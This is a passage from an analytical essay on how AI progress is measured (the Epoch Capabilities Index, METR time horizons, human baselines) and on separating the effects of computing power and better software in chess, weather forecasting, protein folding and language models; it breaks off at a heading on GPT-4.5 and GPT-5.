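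More results would help a forecaster choose between the straight line and the exponential. In the example, a score of 30 in year 10 would fit the line, and a score of 40 would fit the exponential. The forecaster would then know on which scale past progress was regular, and could use that scale without knowing whether it measures true amounts of intelligence. But they would still need a reason beyond the fit to expect the pattern to continue.

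A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a steep curve, but it can't create a sharp corner, because it stretches the progress just before and just after any moment by the same factor. If a graph of AI progress has a sharp corner, either progress changed pace or something changed in the test.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

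Most measures of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model that completes 40% of the tasks has completed twice as many as one that completes 20%, but that doesn't make it twice as able. A score of zero rarely means no ability, and full marks rarely mean complete mastery.

The choice of questions also stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways to write a thousand questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive to small differences in ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wide range of ability, but has so few questions at each level that the results are noisy. A jump of 20 percentage points on a benchmark of 300 maths problems could mean that a model has become much better at maths, or that it has learned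 one technique that 60 similar problems require. Even which of two models ranks higher can depend on how much the hardest problems count, for example if one solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and the other solves 60% and 5%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who use this equation:

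score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If scores rose equally steeply on every benchmark, the equation would be the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent.

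The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every α is halved. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as an IQ of 115 doesn't mean 15% more intelligence than an IQ of 100.

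Epoch AI agrees that the absolute values mean nothing, but treats the ECI as an interval scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. The logistic curve determines which gains count as equal. When α is 1, going from a score of 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% each count as a gain of one unit of capability. Ho and colleagues chose the curve because it is simple and benchmark scores tend to follow an S shape. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

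A more serious problem is that the tests change along with the models, because people write new benchmarks to tell current models apart. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, objects that the scale is unstable because each model's place on it depends on the other models and benchmarks in the data, which change every few months.

This instability could affect the index's most striking feature, an acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units of capability per year before April 2024 and 0.69 per year afterwards. Later that year, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At about the same time, researchers published many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the old tests separated earlier models, steady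 progress could look like an acceleration. The equation corrects for differences in steepness, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted and stretched.

Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look further rather than as proof. Time horizons, a separate measure of AI progress, also rise faster from 2024, so the acceleration may well be real. How far this supports the index depends on how independent the two measures are.

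### What doubles when a time horizon doubles

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it is less clear that a model with the longer horizon is twice as capable.

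METR estimates the horizon with another S-shaped curve:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people and h is the model's horizon. The model's ability enters the equation as log h, so equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's whole set of tasks. The horizon therefore has the same relation to the ECI as ExpElo has to Elo. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon is roughly e^(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability score, so one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. The straight line on the ECI graph and the exponential curve on the horizon graph largely show the same progress.

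Measuring AI capability in minutes leads to strange conclusions. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next version, Opus 4.6. By this measure, the gain of 426 minutes was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 from one-second tasks to 293 minutes. These two models are an extreme case. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates this near the top of METR's range are very uncertain, and with horizons at 80% success the new version added only about 40% as much as all earlier progress. But exponential growth always leads to comparisons like this, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

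The exponential growth in AI time horizons may come partly from people rather than from AI. As problems get harder for somebody, the time they need rises very steeply. A maths student might answer a graduate exam question in an hour, while most other people would first need months with a textbook. If each step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Skilled people also differ greatly in speed. METR found that its own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the outside programmers it had hired to measure how long the tasks take, so the length of an "eight-hour task" depends on whom METR timed.

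Defenders of the time horizon can reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do jobs that take twice as long may be about twice as useful, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. The evidence for that is mixed. In 2025 and early 2026, horizons grew from about one hour to about five, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. Our intuitions might also understate differences in ability, just as our ears make a huge range of sound energy seem like a modest range of loudness.

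*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index covers more kinds of work than METR's coding tasks and is more likely to rise in a straight line if AI progress is linear. It also concedes that an ECI score is abstract, while a time horizon has a concrete meaning.

The time horizon may also have started growing faster in 2024 partly because of the tests. METR's set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the best models had mastered most of the short ones by about the time the trend became steeper. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing ten steps in a row from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration on the graph when models reach the longer tasks. The two measures are not fully independent evidence of an acceleration,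 because in both cases models were moving on to tests with more steps.

### Absolute standards

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and gives a number between 0 and 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run, gets the highest score. The scale is absolute but of little use to forecasters, because nobody knows where humans are on it. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top, but says he can't rule it out.

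ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, is a more practical attempt. It grades tasks rather than ranking models against each other. The researchers label each task with the level it demands of 18 capabilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, using a guide in which experts describe each level. A model's results on these tasks show how high a level of each capability it can usually handle. The researchers compare those levels with a task's demands to predict whether the model will succeed. They tested such predictions for 15 models on kinds of task that were new to the method. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

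Unlike the ECI, ADeLe doesn't depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data, because a task's demands don't change when a new model comes out. But its levels depend on the experts' guide, and we can't assume that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as big as the step from level 3 to level 4. The published results also only go up to models such as OpenAI's o1, which are far behind today's best, and the team has called for a new version.

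The OECD has developed trial indicators that compare AI with human skills. According to the ADeLe Team, experts assign the indicators' levels directly instead of deriving them from test results. This is simpler, but it makes a wrong level harder to detect.

### Which people, and which skills

"Human-level" depends on which humans we mean, so it isn't an absolute standard. Suppose that in the earlier example average people score 60 and specialists score 95. The straight line reaches those scores in years 25 and 42, while the exponential reaches them in years 13 and 16.

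The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts several groups of people on the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. The Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group as if it were another model.

| Group | Capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
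| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet in the Lab's data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not yet in the Lab's data |

This order holds only because the Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the experts. Ordinary volunteers had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models, while the experts and generalists had mostly taken difficult science exams. On one such exam, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, worse than guessing. The equation does not take into account that a chemist would also pass the common-sense tests. Most groups also have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, incentives and access to tools.

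One reader objected that the claims in the table can't be true, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab answered that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models, but that this doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work. Both are right, since they use different standards. The table ranks models and people by their answers to well-defined questions, and most jobs involve much more than that.

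A later version of the scale uses four skills instead of one. By summer 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In long practical tasks on a computer they were about level with skilled generalists, and in abstract puzzles they had probably passed average people but not experts. These results are tentative, because most models and groups have taken only a few of the tests, but they show why a single date for human-level AI can mislead. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about everyday life, so one scale describes people fairly well. AI models often solve hard problems but fail easier ones. They may therefore reach human level on average years before they reach it in their weakest skill, and anyone using premise 2 has to specify which of these levels the compute threshold is for.

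### A faster mind and a more intelligent one

The most direct result of faster hardware is a faster mind. A program that can use all of a machine's computing power does the same thinking in half the time when that power doubles. Speed has a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" has an exact meaning. Hutter argues that greater speed is not the same as greater intelligence. People are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms for reasons other than speed. He also asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent.

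He argues that if a mind and its whole surroundings speed up together, the mind notices nothing. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a limit, because it has no more information than before. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

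Hutter concludes from this distinction that human-level AI might still be very far away if speed has nothing to do with intelligence, people are truly intelligent, and most progress in AI has come from better hardware. The field would then have spent decades making machines faster rather than more intelligent. He calls this "a lot of ifs", and the first is doubtful. Many AI programs find better answers when they have more computing power, and today's reasoning models often solve harder problems when they can work for longer. Faster hardware may therefore give a user a better answer in the same amount of time, which looks like more intelligence from the outside.

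Hutter accepts that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. How much extra speed improves a decision depends on the task and the program. In noughts and crosses, a program that has worked through the few thousand possible positions would play no better on a machine a billion times faster. In chess, no computer has come close to working through every position, so a faster machine can still find better moves.

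## Testing the effect of computing power in games, weather forecasting and protein structure

Chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure are good fields for measuring how much performance improves with computing power, because people have kept scores in all of them for decades and often know how powerful the computers were. The programs are far narrower than human-level AI, but they can show whether performance keeps pace with repeated doublings of computing power.

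The difficulty is that programmers were improving the software while engineers improved the hardware. Researchers have four ways to separate the two.

| Test design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the program, change the machine | How much computing power adds to that program | Ignores programs that only became possible on bigger machines |
| Keep the machine, change the program | How much better software adds at that level of computing power | The answer may differ on a faster or slower machine |
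| Fit a line through many systems from different years (a regression) | How computing power and performance rose together in practice | Software rose in the same years |
| Find a sudden change in the growth of computing power | Whether performance changed pace as well | Such changes are rare, and new software often arrives at the same time |

### Why looking further ahead costs so much

A chess program picks a move by working through possible moves and replies, then evaluating the resulting positions. If each player has b possible moves per turn, looking d turns ahead means evaluating b^d positions. With ten possible moves per turn, four turns lead to 10,000 positions and six turns to a million. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so 400 positions are possible after one move each. In Go, the number is about 130,000.

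We can also turn the formula round to see what extra computing power buys:

turns of look-ahead = log(positions judged) ÷ log(b)

If a game has ten possible moves per turn, a program needs ten times the computing power to look one more turn ahead, so a doubling adds 0.3 of a turn. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Good programs ignore most of the moves that look hopeless. If that leaves about three moves to examine per turn, ten times the computing power adds two turns instead of one, but the computing power needed still grows exponentially with depth. Programs can also use computing power to judge each position more carefully, as AlphaZero does, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how strength should grow.

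A traditional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves physical equations for each one. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes takes eight times the computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016, which would take about 13,000 times the computing power by that rule. Forecasters also run the same model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge.

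### Six decades of records

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical data on computing power and performance in five fields. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019. They rated programs by their games against people until 2006, and by the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For weather, they compared the computing capacity of NOAA, the US weather agency, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

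| Field | Measure | Change for ten times the computing power | R² | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 0.88 | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 0.49 | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | Average error | −0.33°F | 0.94 | 22 |
| Temperature seven days ahead | Average error | −0.30°F | 0.73 | 18 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure (0 to 100) | +6.7 | 0.87 | 5 |
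| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Share of wells that find oil or gas | +43 percentage points | 0.85 | 33 |

R² is the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line. Thompson and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of progress.

A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the chess result comes to about 73 Elo points per doubling. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, ratings would rise by about 49 points a year. A player with a 73-point lead scores about 60% against the weaker player, so each doubling would give a program a clear advantage over its predecessor, though it would still lose many games.

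In weather forecasting, each doubling of computing power reduces the temperature error by about a tenth of a degree. Reducing it by one degree therefore takes roughly a thousand times the computing power, or fifteen years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, but NOAA's computing power had to grow by about half every year.

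The gain in chess looks steady partly because it is measured in Elo. On Felten's exponential version of Elo, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a program's strength by four. Weather forecasting is a better example of diminishing returns, because its error is measured in degrees, which have a fixed size, and zero error means a perfect forecast.

The protein result is based on only five systems, the only ones whose computing power Thompson and colleagues could work out from about 200 papers from a series of prediction contests. One of the five figures is an estimate, because they assumed that DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 used four times as much computing power as another program. The oil result covers only BP, because they dropped three other companies whose data points were too few or unreliable. It also depends on a correction for oil getting harder to find. They estimate that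 BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing power.

### What the regression can't separate

The derived rate of 49 points a year nearly matches the 50 or so that Felten found in his graph of chess ratings. Felten, writing for CITP, believed that the algorithms had also improved exponentially, whereas the match would seem to attribute all the progress to hardware. The match is also partly a coincidence, because computing power in the chess data grew by only 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At 242 points per tenfold increase, this growth accounts for 34 of the 38 points that programs gained each year.

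Even 34 is likely to be too high. In the same data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in chess computing power and 98% of the variation in NOAA's. Computing power in these fields rose so steadily that anything else that improved steadily would fit the results about as well. Suppose that half of the rating gains came from better programs and half from faster machines, both at a constant rate. A regression on computing power alone would attribute all of the gains to hardware, with an R² close to 1. Weather forecasting has the same problem, because satellites and equations also improved.

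A regression on such data doesn't normally establish a cause, so Thompson and colleagues rely on experiments by the engineers in each field. At NOAA, for instance, staff can let a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual one and check whether the forecast improves. The agency uses such results when it asks for money for a bigger machine. Thompson and colleagues also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers without good evidence that the extra computing power helped.

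This is a good reason to believe that computing power improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that each tenfold increase improves them by a third of a degree. An engineer who doubles the running time of one model measures the effect of hardware alone, while the regression also includes the effect of about 45 years of improvements to the models. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this when they say that computing power's share includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Some of those changes would have been useless on older machines, so it is reasonable to credit hardware with part of their effect, but others would have helped on any machine.

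### When computing power changed pace

A stricter test compares changes in computing power and performance instead of their levels. If computing power drives performance, performance should rise most at the steps where computing power rises most. Thompson and colleagues ran this test as a check on their main results. In chess, the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 242 points to 93, with an R² of only 0.03. In Go, the estimate stayed closer to the main result, at 209 points. For three-day weather forecasts, the effect fell from 0.33 to 0.21 degrees, and for forecasts of four to seven days they found no statistically significant effect.

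This test can understate the effect of hardware, because it assumes that a new computer helps at once, while programmers may need years to make full use of it. Errors in the estimates of computing power also matter more when only changes are compared. The low figures therefore don't prove that hardware had little effect, but they show how much of the close fit came from computing power and performance both rising over time.

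The chess data also have a real break after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The cost of the machines in the data then fell, because nobody needed a supercomputer to win any more. In 2021, a good desktop computer running Stockfish, the leading free chess program, still examined fewer positions than Deep Blue, about 78 million a second, but its rating was several hundred points above Kasparov's. Counting positions is a crude measure, since a modern program does different work on each one. But if ratings had depended mainly on the number of positions, they should have fallen when developers gave up supercomputers, and they kept rising.

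Go shows why breaks can be hard to interpret. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo started running it on supercomputers, but they had also adopted a new search method that tries out many possible continuations of a game at random. The next peak in spending came in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol using roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. AlphaGo was also a new kind of program, so we can't separate the effect of hardware from that of software in either case.

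### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

Chess programs are small enough to move easily between machines, so amateurs can run the controlled experiments that the historical data lack. The best known are by hippke, who writes on the forum LessWrong. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and older programs. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a 2019 computer. It still reached Kasparov's level of 2,850 at about 68 million instructions per second, the speed of an ordinary desktop computer in 1994.

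So the hardware needed to beat Kasparov was on sale three years before Deep Blue beat him, at a tiny fraction of the price, but nobody had yet written the program. Anyone who took Deep Blue's computing power as the minimum for champion-level chess would have set the minimum far too high, because Deep Blue's win showed only how much computing power was enough with the software of 1997.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) ran the opposite experiment, putting an old program on a new machine. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium PC. On a rented modern server, it could examine about 200 times as many positions per move. It then played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal terms, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From these results, hippke estimated Rebel's new rating at about 2,689, a gain of 274 points. Two more experiments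 tested Stockfish 3 on a faster machine and looked for the speed at which Stockfish 13 would play only as well as Rebel.

| Program | Change in computing power | Change in rating | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 200 times more | +274 | 120 |
| Stockfish 8 | 1,500 times less | −550 | 170 |
| Stockfish 3 | 8 times more | +189 | 210 |
| Stockfish 13 | 900 times less | −940 | 320 |

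The regression's estimate of 242 points lies inside this range, as do the 200 points that the Deep Blue team expected from a tenfold increase when planning their machine. Computing power therefore has a large effect of its own, but the size of that effect differs almost threefold between programs, so a forecaster cannot assume it will stay the same from one decade's software to the next. By hippke's analysis, each further tenfold increase in a program's computing power adds less than the one before. Matches between versions of the same program also exaggerate the differences in strength. Stockfish 13 was 631 points better than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points better on an independent rating list.

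The share of chess progress credited to hardware depends on whether we change the hardware or the software first. Stockfish 13 on a modern PC is rated 1,215 points above Rebel 6 on its 1994 PC, and hippke credits 23% of that gap to hardware because Rebel gained 274 points from running on a faster machine. If we change the software first, we need to estimate how Stockfish 13 would perform if it examined only as many positions as Rebel did in 1994. At 320 points per tenfold increase in positions examined, its rating would be about 2,900. Better software would then account for about 480 points of the gap, and the faster machine for the remaining 730, or 60%.

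Both percentages are valid, but they differ because better software gets more out of the same hardware. Part of the gain therefore comes from combining the two, and it is counted toward whichever change comes second. The second calculation is rougher than the first, because a 1994 PC could barely run Stockfish 13's neural network. But the result for Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, was similar, at 2,850.

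Faster hardware has also helped improve the software. Stockfish's developers ask volunteers to donate hours or days of computer time for games that test whether a proposed change helps. An experiment that runs the finished program on a 1994 computer doesn't count the computing power used to improve it.

Protein folding also has a controlled test. The group behind Rosetta@home, which uses idle time on volunteers' computers, kept its software the same and increased the number of candidate structures it calculated for each protein. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in computing power, but their table of results gives 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the ones in the main analysis, the gain is 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 in the regression.

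If the table is right, more than nine tenths of the apparent effect of computing power on the hardest proteins came from changes in method. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the old software would need about 33 such increases to gain even 10 points, which is more computing power than anyone could ever build. DeepMind's AlphaFold programs used far more computing power than most of their rivals, but they also learned from known protein structures, which Rosetta would not have done however much computing power it had. But AlphaFold could not have run on the computers of the 1990s. The regression probably better describes what happens when researchers can choose new methods to suit bigger machines, while the Rosetta test better describes what happens when they can't.

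### The predicted plateau in chess

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten said he expected ratings to stop rising within a few years because he thought the best programs were already close to his limit of about 3,600.

By 2020 Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Later that year the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and Stockfish 12 gained about 130 more points, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In 2026 Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points and Stockfish 19 up to 44 more. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 18.

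Some current ratings are well above 3,600, which doesn't show that Felten's limit was too low, because a rating only compares a program with others on the same list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, though the same group of testers keeps both lists, which are for variants of chess. Pohl (2026) simply fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 on his list, and calls the unit "Celo" because he thinks ratings at this level no longer correspond to human ones.

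Following a single list over time is safer. CCRL, the group that Banks belongs to, adjusts the thinking time on its main lists to match one processor from 2013, so a rise in ratings there comes almost entirely from software. On its list for longer games, ratings rose 379 points from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021, or about 47 a year. The best rating on that list in July 2021 was 3,547. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, a post from 2025, gives 3,644 for Stockfish 17.1, a rise of about 25 points a year. In fast games, the leader's rating rose even more slowly, from 3,745 in July 2021 to 3,792 in May 2026, or about 10 points a year (CCRL, 2026).

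Ratings have kept rising for more than eight years after Felten's forecast, but at half their earlier pace or less. Such a slowdown would be expected near a limit, though the lists can't show where that limit is. Gains shrink there because two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, and a draw adds little to the better player's rating.

The same progress looks much faster if we measure the computing power it saves. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 17, from 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at about the same quality. A sixfold gain in three years is equivalent to computing power doubling about every fourteen months. Over roughly the same years, CCRL's ratings rose by only 10 to 25 points a year. When a program is already close to perfect, even a large gain in efficiency can improve its results only slightly.

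### Weather forecasts with less computing power

In weather forecasting, the old relation between computing power and accuracy stopped holding after Thompson and colleagues collected their data. The new models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving physical equations. ECMWF put the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), its own model of this kind, into daily operation in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS is up to 20% more accurate than the best physics-based models on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

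In July of that year ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time from slightly different starting conditions. It runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based model, but its grid boxes are 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 for the physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) still considers the physics-based model essential for fine detail.

NOAA, whose records supplied the weather data for the regression, now also runs machine-learning models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources of the traditional system. If the relationship between computing power and forecast error in NOAA's records were fixed, that reduction would add about 0.8°F to the error of a three-day forecast. NOAA says the new models may instead extend useful forecasts by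 18 to 24 hours.

Each forecast does use less computing power, but the total reduction is smaller because these figures exclude the computing power used to train the models and to produce their training data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. The same kind of physics-based analysis usually supplies the starting point for each new forecast. Daryl Kleist, who helps to run the centre that built NOAA's models, attributes much of their accuracy to such data.

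Much of the computation in weather prediction therefore now happens before a forecast is run. Agencies spent decades running physics-based models, and a neural network trained on the results can now produce a forecast with very little computation. Counting only the operations in each forecast would make weather prediction seem to need almost no computing power, while counting only the agencies' supercomputers could hide the shift entirely.

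ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that could reduce this dependence. It learns directly from the readings of satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft, and does not need a physics-based model for training or for starting each forecast. So far it uses only some of the available observations, and it has not replaced ECMWF's operational systems. ECMWF is also still investing in the older method. It has begun to produce ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that covers more than 75 years, with the first data due towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

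## Separating computing power from better software in language models

In language models, as in chess and weather forecasting, the gains from computing power are hard to separate from the gains from better software. Developers have trained each generation with far more computing power while also changing the networks, the training methods and the data. Moravec's early forecast assumed that software would keep pace with hardware. To judge that assumption, we need to know how fast the software has improved and whether it would have improved without the extra computing power.

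### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how this error falls as developers use bigger models, more data or more training compute. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla. With the constants that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, take from it, the formula is

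loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No model can get below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the avoidable error, which comes from having too small a model and too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. With the best split, the formula reduces to

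loss = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10^19 ÷ C)^0.154

where C is the training compute in FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Avoidable error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.45 | 12% |
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 13% |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 | 18% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable error, and each doubling removes about 10%. Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the compute, or nearly ten years if computing power doubles every eighteen months.

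The formula predicts the loss well, but not which tasks a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. As an invented example, suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to calculate, but its loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. Increasing computing power from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss about 400 times as much, and we can't tell from the formula whether arithmetic is among the things that improved.

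A model with lower prediction error may still score worse on benchmarks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published designs and settings of several well-known ones. At the largest budget they tested, the NeoX design predicted unseen text better than the older GPT-2 design but scored lower on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. The benchmark scores are noisy, so the lower score may be due to chance.

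A model's loss also depends on the text it is tested on. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial maths problems, code and exam questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably still contains far more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. This information has little practical use, but Llama 2 could well have the lower loss on such text.

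### Capability and training compute

Ho and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the capability scores they had calculated from benchmarks, the basis of the ECI. They related these scores to training compute with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the gain from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Newer models usually have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to all of them would overstate the effect of compute, as in the records for chess and weather. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and each with four models.

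| Model family | k | Yearly reduction in the compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |

The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so reaching the same capability took about a sixth of the training compute needed the year before (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9).

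The central estimate of 6 times a year is very uncertain. Across the three families, the estimates run from 1, which means no software progress, to 50. A low k means compute adds little, so more of the progress must come from software. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the result for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to leave it out. They got a higher central estimate, 9 times a year, when they followed the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

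By this equation, if training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds about 0.27 units of capability a year, slightly less than software does. Together they come close to the 0.55 units a year that the best models actually gained. This agreement doesn't confirm the split between compute and software, because b is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain.

The estimate of k also depends on which models are included. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fitted one line through Epoch AI's data on many models and found that a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. Within Meta's model families, the slope converts to only about 9 to 11 points for the same increase. At least part of the difference probably comes from better methods in the newer models, because a single line attributes the effect of those methods to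 compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

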